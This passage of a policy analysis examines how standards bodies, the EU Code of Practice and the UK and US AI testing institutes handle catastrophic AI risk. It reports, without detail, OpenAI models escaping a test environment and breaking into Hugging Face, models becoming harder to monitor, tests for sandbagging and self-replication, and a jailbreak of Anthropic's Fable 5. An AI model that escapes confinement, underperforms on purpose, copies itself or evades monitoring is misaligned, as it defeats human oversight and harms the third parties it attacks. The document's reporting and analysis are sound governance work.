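A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the standard's definition of risk until the question came up in Europe, where the text would have legal effect. The Commission's ruling, rather than a national vote, kept the definition out of the European text. A custodian of a shared risk method would need a similar outside check, particularly on thresholds.

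The companies with the most influence in these committees are not quite the ones that a frontier method would constrain. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent, because they have no tradition of standards work and little reason to take it up. Their absence lowers the risk that they will shape the standards to suit themselves, but the committees then lack the people who know the models best.

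### Settled questions and unsettled ones

Roberts and Ziosi studied whether formal bodies could standardise fairness in large language models. They drew on 50 interviews with people who write standards, use them or work in competing institutions. The interviewees named four weaknesses: slowness, uneven participation, weak incentives to adopt standards, and the difficulty of settling questions of value by technical consensus. One pointed out that it would be illegal in the UK to use a standard built on the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's as a possible sign of discrimination.

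Not every finding about fairness standards carries over to catastrophic risk. The problem of values is probably milder, because no country's law regards a mass-casualty attack as acceptable, though countries could still disagree about how much risk to tolerate in return for the benefits of AI. The problem of speed is probably worse. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly because it was a relatively mature topic, and the science of testing for catastrophic capabilities is much younger. Secrecy is an added problem that fairness standards hardly face. A committee with experts from 45 countries can't keep a test secret or discuss in detail how a model helped somebody make a pathogen.

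Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO's attempts at internet standards failed. They rejected this because AI companies, unlike internet companies, don't need common standards to make their products work. They also rejected speeding up formal standards work in general, because that would weaken the consensus that gives formal standards their authority and still leave the formal bodies slower than industry consortia or government institutes.

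They propose that formal bodies settle "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established practices that change slowly, while faster organisations write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to test its models before release, and a benchmark from MLCommons could be one of the tests. For a shared risk method, formal bodies would set the process rules and basic definitions, such as what counts as severe harm, and faster organisations would set the tests and parameters. Harm scenarios fall between these two groups.

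The arrangement depends on links between the two kinds of organisation, and these links are patchy. MLCommons has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the government institutes that test frontier models had only weak ties to those committees.

It also leaves open how a standard, which changes slowly, should refer to a test that changes quickly. If a harmonised standard named a particular version of a test, developers who used that version would keep the presumption of conformity even after it stopped working, and the committee would need to publish a new edition to replace it. If the standard required the latest version, whoever maintained the test could change a company's legal position without any vote or review by the Commission. A safer course would resemble the split suggested for Thomas's supervisor, in which the standard would set conditions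 that any test must meet and the maintainers could replace tests within those conditions. The conditions could include a control group with specified tools, a minimum number of participants and a date by which somebody must check that the test still distinguishes between models.

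## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

For the most capable AI models, the EU uses a code of practice instead of a harmonised standard. Companies can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers catastrophic risk. Independent experts wrote it in nine months, less than a quarter of the time that Europe's standards committees took to produce their first harmonised standard under the Act.

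### Outside drafters and a public approver

Several bodies share the custodian's powers. The European Commission appointed the drafters, who were 13 independent experts according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them wrote the safety chapter: the chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs, including Marta Ziosi, who also studied formal standards with Roberts.

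The experts issued a first draft in November 2024, a second around the turn of the year and a third in March 2025. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

Public bodies handle approval and enforcement. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, interprets the code and judges whether companies follow it. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but nobody keeps a shared set of held-out tests. Article 56 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) also lets the Commission go further and give a code "general validity" across the EU, which it has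 not done so far.

The EU budget pays for the AI Office, so developers cannot threaten its income as members could threaten the Forum's. It does face political pressure. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

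### From identifying a risk to reporting it

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations, a tenth of the threshold Thomas proposed for the United States. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence of steps that a company must complete before releasing such a model.

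The company first identifies the risks. It must always include four: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

For each risk, it then writes scenarios and traces how the model could lead to harm. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate".

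The rules on evaluation are more specific. Testers must draw out at least as much capability as the attackers in the scenario could, and must minimise the chance that a model deceives them by underperforming. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless the company can show that the model is no riskier than one it has already cleared, or it searched early for evaluators and found none who were qualified. The company then estimates how likely and severe the harm is.

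The company decides whether a risk is acceptable using tiers it has defined in its own framework. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also adds a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that might fail. If the risk is too high, the company must not go ahead. It has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and start again from the first step.

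The requirement for an unreached tier is awkward for a company whose model has reached the top of its own scale. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no level above "Critical", which Astra reached for cybersecurity in September 2026. On a plain reading of the Code, OpenAI then had to define a higher level. This keeps a warning level ahead of the model, but it also means that crossing the highest tier does not necessarily stop a release.

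As the last step, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time of release. The report must contain the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and a detailed justification for going ahead. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company may redact only what national security law requires, so the AI Office can see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment, if it belongs in the report. The company publishes a summary, without sensitive commercial information, only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

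### Two compliant estimates

Developers A and B from the earlier worked example could both sign the code. For the same model, A estimated 0.02 added successful attacks a year and B estimated 0.4. The chapter would narrow that gap. A's figure of 90 per cent blocked came from counting the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The code requires companies to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, so A would have to let skilled people try to break its safeguards, and the figure would probably fall.

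The other choices would stay open:

| Choice | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group for the uplift factor | People with today's search engines and older chatbots | People with the tools of 2021 |
| Time allowed for attacks on the safeguards | One day | One week |
| Form of the estimate | "Unlikely" with "high" impact | A number of attacks a year |
| Next tier, not yet reached | Three times the baseline success rate | Ten times the baseline success rate |

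Both reports would comply, because the chapter allows estimates in words, numbers or a mix of the two and sets no reference date for the baseline. In that respect it gives developers about as much freedom as the Forum's 2025 reports do.

The AI Office could still learn more than an outside reader. Each Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. With the original figures, A would report 0.2 attacks a year before safeguards and 0.02 after, and B would report 0.8 and 0.4. An official could see how far the companies disagree about uplift and about safeguards, and could ask each about its control group. If A reported only "unlikely", the official could not calculate how far they disagree.

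This is already a practical problem for biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The evaluations also concentrate on ordinary public release and cover trusted access programmes less consistently, although these programmes can change a model's risk. The AI Act asks for evaluation under "standardised protocols", but the code does not supply any. Similarly, *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) concludes that companies get too little guidance on turning the requirements into effective risk management.

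A shared method would have to fix the rule for combining test results as well as the tests. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the code's four compulsory risks and evaluated 18 models. With the same models and benchmarks, scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they switched from averaging the results to worst-case aggregation.

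Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a public taxonomy of such decisions, including what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. Companies would have to disclose their choices but could still make them freely. This would be an easy first step, and officials could see which conventions differ most. It would not make two estimates comparable, because a reader who knows that A and B used different control groups still cannot convert one result into the other.

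Two passages also let the reference point move. A company can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to a reference model, and it may disregard minor capability gains that cause no material increase in risk. The chapter does not limit how often a company can do this, so the "risk creep" that the Forum described is possible here too. The chapter provides some protection, since a newer model can become a reference only after a full assessment, and a company must look for new harm scenarios each time. But models on the market before July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

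The other passage exempts a model from the security rules if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption is reasonable because an attacker would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it lets the least cautious developer of open models partly decide whether the rules apply.

### Disputes over the drafts

The drafters argued hardest about which risks to include. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as harm to fundamental rights. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. In the final chapter, discrimination is one of many examples that companies draw on when they compile their own lists, and the four compulsory risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns. The compromise mostly favored the people worried about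 extreme risks. The short compulsory list suits a shared method for catastrophic risk because it leaves fewer scenarios to agree on.

The copyright chapter became stricter, so the drafts did not simply loosen under industry pressure. The law firm Freshfields found that unqualified commitments in the final version had replaced the third draft's "best efforts" wording. Participants also could not count on keeping any gain until the end. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that a change the experts had accepted at that stage might not survive.

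Both sides complained about the process. Campaigners, including Corporate Europe Observatory, objected that developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. The drafters did hold separate sessions for developers, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists these "provider workshops" as a channel for comments, alongside a survey and the general working groups. When the final text came out, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called it "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. She was trying to persuade companies to sign, but her description also suited the campaigners' argument.

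Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

The drafters answered both complaints in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They said providers, civil society and independent experts had given several rounds of feedback on the chapter, and that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They also said they had written it for only about 5 to 15 companies. They expected hundreds of models to exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to narrow the rules to risks specific to the frontier.

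The legal constraints make the campaigners' suspicion hard to test. The chapter's greatest concession to developers is that each decides how much risk is acceptable. Lobbying could explain this, but so could the Act, which sets no level of acceptable risk for the drafters to apply. The glossary is more revealing because it defines "best practice" as what providers accept as the best available methods, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. If the leading companies settle on a weak method, they lower the standard for everyone, unless the AI Office is prepared to say that the state of the art is something else.

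Meta's objection also has some basis. Signatories promise to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. The drafters cite recitals 114 and 115 of the Act for this, but recitals explain a law without creating duties of their own.

### Signatories and refusals

The code has wider support among frontier developers than any other common text on catastrophic risk. Five of the Forum's six members signed all of it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral did too. xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu have not signed either.

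The number of signatories has fallen. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21, plus xAI. All the large developers on the first list were still there, so the change hardly matters for catastrophic risk.

Companies that sign the code get mostly procedural benefits. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and says it will focus on whether they adhere to the code, which makes enforcement more predictable. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits are weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard provides, because under the code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

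Refusing to sign the code gives a company less freedom than it might appear to, because the company must still meet the Act's requirements and the code influences how the Commission judges its alternative. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to have complied with the code's three chapters in another way. Meta, which rejected the code, could argue for a different method but would have to justify it against the code.

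The companies that signed the code share less of a method than their signatures suggest. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices match the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Other companies can do the same for quite different practices. METR (2025) published a framework template, drawn mainly from the safety chapter, that mixes example wording with blank sections for each developer to fill in.

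### Revising the code

The drafters asked the Commission for regular reviews of the code, such as every two years, and for emergency updates in very rare cases that could take effect immediately. The Commission's opinion on the code accepted a similar schedule. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the AI Office is to coordinate updates at least every two years, and these can be made earlier in response to new technology, emerging risks or enforcement experience.

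A review on that schedule would be due in the summer of 2027. By early December 2026 the text was 17 months old and the Commission had not revised it, even though AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked real companies that year.

The lag does less damage because the chapter names no particular test. Signatories must use evaluations that are at least state of the art, so a company that relied on an outdated benchmark would break its commitment even if the text hadn't changed. Signatories must also update their Model Reports when events undermine the validity of their evaluations, and every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would have been a clear reason for an update if a company's safety case had rested on that benchmark. But each company replaces the test on its own, so two companies may choose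 different replacements.

Companies must also reassess their whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it inadequate. They must forecast when they will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. These forecasts could give the AI Office early warning that part of the method will soon fail, a warning that no other custodian routinely receives.

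Guidance is the Commission's quicker tool, but it has been slow so far. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the Commission published on 28 October 2026, explains how to divide responsibility for risk inside a company and includes a checklist. It took more than 15 months and covers the process rules, the layer that needs updating least. Companies have no comparable guide to baselines or to the size of a safety margin. The AI Office has arranged a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which assessors work inside a developer, so more guidance on testing may follow.

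The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories to keep application of the code consistent. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could feed into risk assessments. The taskforce could settle conventions quickly because the companies that would have to use them already belong to it. For the same reason, the AI Office would be unwise to settle thresholds there without outsiders.

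The AI Office is also short-staffed. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody in the office was assigned to watch the frontier. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 just before enforcement began, and the New York Times counted about 40 people in the safety unit two months later. The office has made some progress on detection. In November it presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

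### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Every recipient had to answer questions about its general duties, and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had recommended in 2025.

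In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Under the code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and OpenAI notified the EU. But the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the break-in fell into what the New York Times called a murky area for enforcement.

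Here the code reaches further than the law clearly does, so the dispute about scope has practical consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to manage risk during development. The Commission has promised to judge signatories by their adherence to the code, so it can ask why their safeguards failed during a test. Fining them is harder, because a fine requires a breach of the Act, and a company could argue that the Act never covered the test. If that argument succeeded, the commitments on development, which matter most for a model that speeds up its own developer's research, would depend on companies' goodwill.

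In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month a group of NGOs, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for enough capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

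The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation would probably take many months. If it led to a decision about the companies' risk assessments, the AI Office would have to explain what an adequate assessment looks like for at least one model, and other signatories would have a precedent to compare theirs with.

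## Government institutes in the UK, the US and their international network

The UK and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models before release, partly with held-out tests that developers have never seen. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, change it or delay it. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, but it does not keep a shared set of held-out tests.

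### Access without legal powers

The UK founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its staff test what models can do in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and autonomous work, and how well companies' safeguards resist attack. By late 2025 they had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. Most documents about the centre still call it CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include making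 voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of national security risks and helping industry write voluntary standards. The centre also assesses foreign models and works to secure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

CAISI has much less money than AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for this year, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, CAISI's basic allocation would pay for ten such engineers and leave nothing for computing power.

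CAISI has good access to models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release and study them afterwards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. The five companies include xAI, which is not in the Frontier Model Forum, but exclude Forum members Meta and Amazon.

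Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This helps in estimating risk because one team can test the same model with and without its safeguards. The team can measure both the uplift factor and the share blocked, the two numbers on which developers A and B differed.

Nobody in the US government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer thinks it has more influence. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Fable and Mythos models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that AISI has more influence, but the developers write those documents and may have left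 out findings that CAISI reported.

### Test tools and draft guidance

AISI's most reusable product is Inspect, free software for running evaluations that includes many public benchmarks. Teams that use it can still choose different prompts and settings, but they can more easily see where their set-ups differ.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI's tests without disclosing their contents. For chemistry and biology, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on which PhD-level experts score 48 and 38 per cent. In harder tasks, a model writes a laboratory protocol and an automated grader scores it out of ten. A score below five means that an essential component is missing. AISI then checked some of the protocols in a laboratory, which matters for a risk estimate because it links the grade to whether the procedure works.

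AISI has also measured uplift directly. It found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet.

This odds ratio of 4.7 cannot go straight into the formula from the worked estimate, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, whereas the uplift factor compares chances. If 5 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply a success rate of about 20 per cent with AI and an uplift factor of 4. If half had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 82 per cent and the factor only 1.6. With the 5 per cent baseline, the two ends of the interval give factors of 2.6 and 5.9. Because the formula subtracts 1 from the factor, the higher risk estimate is three times the lower. Writing a protocol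 is also only one early step in an attack.

AISI's figures go out of date quickly. It reported that by mid-2025 the best models could complete cyber tasks that take an expert just over an hour, and that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate it would have reached four or five hours by November 2026, when METR found models completing software tasks that take a working week. The two sets of tasks differ, and AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, but a developer that relied on that figure would probably have forecast far too low. The report was AISI's first public analysis of trends from its two years of testing. It covers models released up to October 2025 and deliberately does not compare developers.

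CAISI has published more guidance, most of it in draft. NIST issued a second public draft of its guidelines on misuse risk in January 2025. NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, followed about a year later.

The US government has also begun to collect tests that developers cannot train on. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. Its 600 questions, which Scale has kept private, are about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about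 67 per cent. The models also answered most questions they had recognised as possibly dangerous, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

DualChem appeared 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership. METR's time horizon would grow about tenfold in that time if it doubled every six months, so a custodian would have to produce its second test much faster. Scale is also not a neutral supplier, because Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025, though without voting rights.

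Outsiders cannot check DualChem's private questions for faults. OpenAI could read the public problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale also built, and estimated that about 30 per cent of them were faulty. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a compromise, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive data, such as questions on weapons. A second institute could then inspect the withheld questions, and the two countries already have a forum where they could arrange this.

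### The international network and its joint tests

Ten governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator. The members compare and improve ways of testing models, but do not approve models or set thresholds.

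The network's members have run three joint tests, mainly to compare methods rather than rank models. In November 2024 they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text and several languages. The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In July 2025 the members tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber skills. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK, Singapore and Japan led the second and third exercises. The United States belongs to the network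 and hosted the San Diego meeting, but it is not on the published list of participants for either of these exercises.

Small choices in how a test is set up can change a result as much as a better model would. In an invented example, two institutes put the same 100 chemistry questions to the same model, which correctly answers 60 per cent of the questions it does not refuse. Institute A uses a standard prompt, and the model refuses 30 questions, so it scores 42. Institute B rewrites the prompt until the model refuses only 5, and it scores 57. If experts score 48, as they do on AISI's chemistry set, A reports a model below expert level and B reports one above it.

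A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and splits long tasks into steps, has a similar effect. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffold achieved an average success rate on SWE-bench almost 40 per cent higher than that of the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. An institute that tested only the plain model would have underestimated what attackers could soon do with it.

The network's first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), addresses this problem by recommending that evaluators always grade answers by the same criteria. They may vary the prompts to find out the most a model can do, but they should record each change and its effect. Under this guidance, both A and B could defend their scores if they had stated their aims in advance. B's approach suits a catastrophic risk better, because an attacker would also keep rewriting the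 prompt.

But the guidance covers only a small part of what a shared risk method needs. It applies to automated tests that someone else has already written. It excludes the interpretation of results, as well as human uplift studies and attacks on safeguards, which supply the uplift factor and the share blocked. It refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents. The ten members took 20 months to agree on it, even though they say new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. They plan to work on agents next.

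The text also relies heavily on one member, the United States. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, citing the first public draft. NIST (2026) said in February that the network's early consensus reflected CAISI's own work and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. This reliance need not make the guidance worse, since NIST is good at measurement, but the other nine members would be vulnerable if Washington changed or abandoned the draft.

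### The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model without having an agreed way to judge it. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners to use in defending computer systems. Three days later, after officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended everyone's access because it could not check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described the order as the first known use of export control powers of its kind and noted Anthropic's complaint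 that the government had sent no detailed written support for its position.

Anthropic defended itself by comparing the jailbreak with what other models could do, a baseline that shifts as models improve. It found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including small and older ones, could also write the one working demonstration of an attack that the jailbreak had produced. The jailbreak therefore added almost nothing to what models already on sale could do, though it might have looked serious compared with the tools of 2023. Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act, and the Commerce Department could have defended either conclusion.

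The department then lifted its controls in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

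CAISI had the relevant expertise but little say over the controls. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's finding was as much a reason not to impose the controls as to lift them. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department acted, but the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury Secretary and the president's chief of staff pressed to reopen access.

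Afterwards Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, a significant amount of computing power, and evaluations that officials could use on other companies. This is useful to a centre with $10 million a year. But the centre would depend on Anthropic, a company it tests, for part of its equipment, and a shared method built partly from Anthropic's evaluations could favour the risks that Anthropic already measures well. CAISI would reduce this danger by accepting contributions from several developers and making the final selection itself.

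### Political control over the testers

The Forum's members can withdraw their fees, whereas the danger for a government institute is that politicians can replace its director, change its priorities or stop it from publishing. All three happened to CAISI in 2026.

In April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the NIST director has since done both jobs. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. By November the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally,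 two former officials told the Associated Press in the article ABC News carried. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others argue the closer tie could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Members of both parties have objected to the halt to publication. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna questioned the Commerce Secretary about the halt, especially as it applied to reports on Chinese models (Khanna 2026). ABC News reported that in November the centre was still not publishing its research. However, the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt either did not cover everything or did not take effect at once.

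Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June, gave part of the method to agencies other than NIST. The order calls for classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency leads that work with four other bodies. Developers may volunteer to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order did not define which models it covers and provided no new money.

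In August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to review a draft of the vetting framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish it. Only the companies that choose to take part will know the details. A custodian has good reason to hide test questions from developers, but the public needs to see the rules officials use to judge the answers. Otherwise it cannot tell whether companies are treated equally.

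Changes in government priorities would also affect the method's harm scenarios. According to its page, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples don't include loss of control, which is one of four compulsory risks in the EU's Code. AISI also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, but it still tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers or deliberately underperform. In its tests, models' success rates for self-replication rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A US custodian that kept to demonstrable risks would have had little reason to track that trend, because nobody had yet seen a model try to copy itself unprompted.

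Congress could make the centre more stable. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. A statute would make it harder for a president to close the centre or strip it of its tasks, but it would also need to set fixed terms and publication deadlines to stop a president from replacing the director or delaying a report.

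### Classified knowledge and the lack of a product

Governments know things about attackers that no company does. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to make a weapon, what stopped them and how many are still trying. This is the best available evidence for the number of attempts and the baseline success rate, two parameters that a developer can mostly only guess. It would also improve the harm scenarios, because testers could check whether a model removes the obstacle that stopped a real attacker.

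Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to get classified information to testers do not exist in usable form. CAISI does run a taskforce of security experts from several agencies who take part in its evaluations, so testers have some access. But outsiders cannot reproduce an estimate that uses classified figures. The custodian could publish its method with a range for the secret parameters and withhold the exact values. Little would be lost, because attempts and the baseline cancel out when the method compares models.

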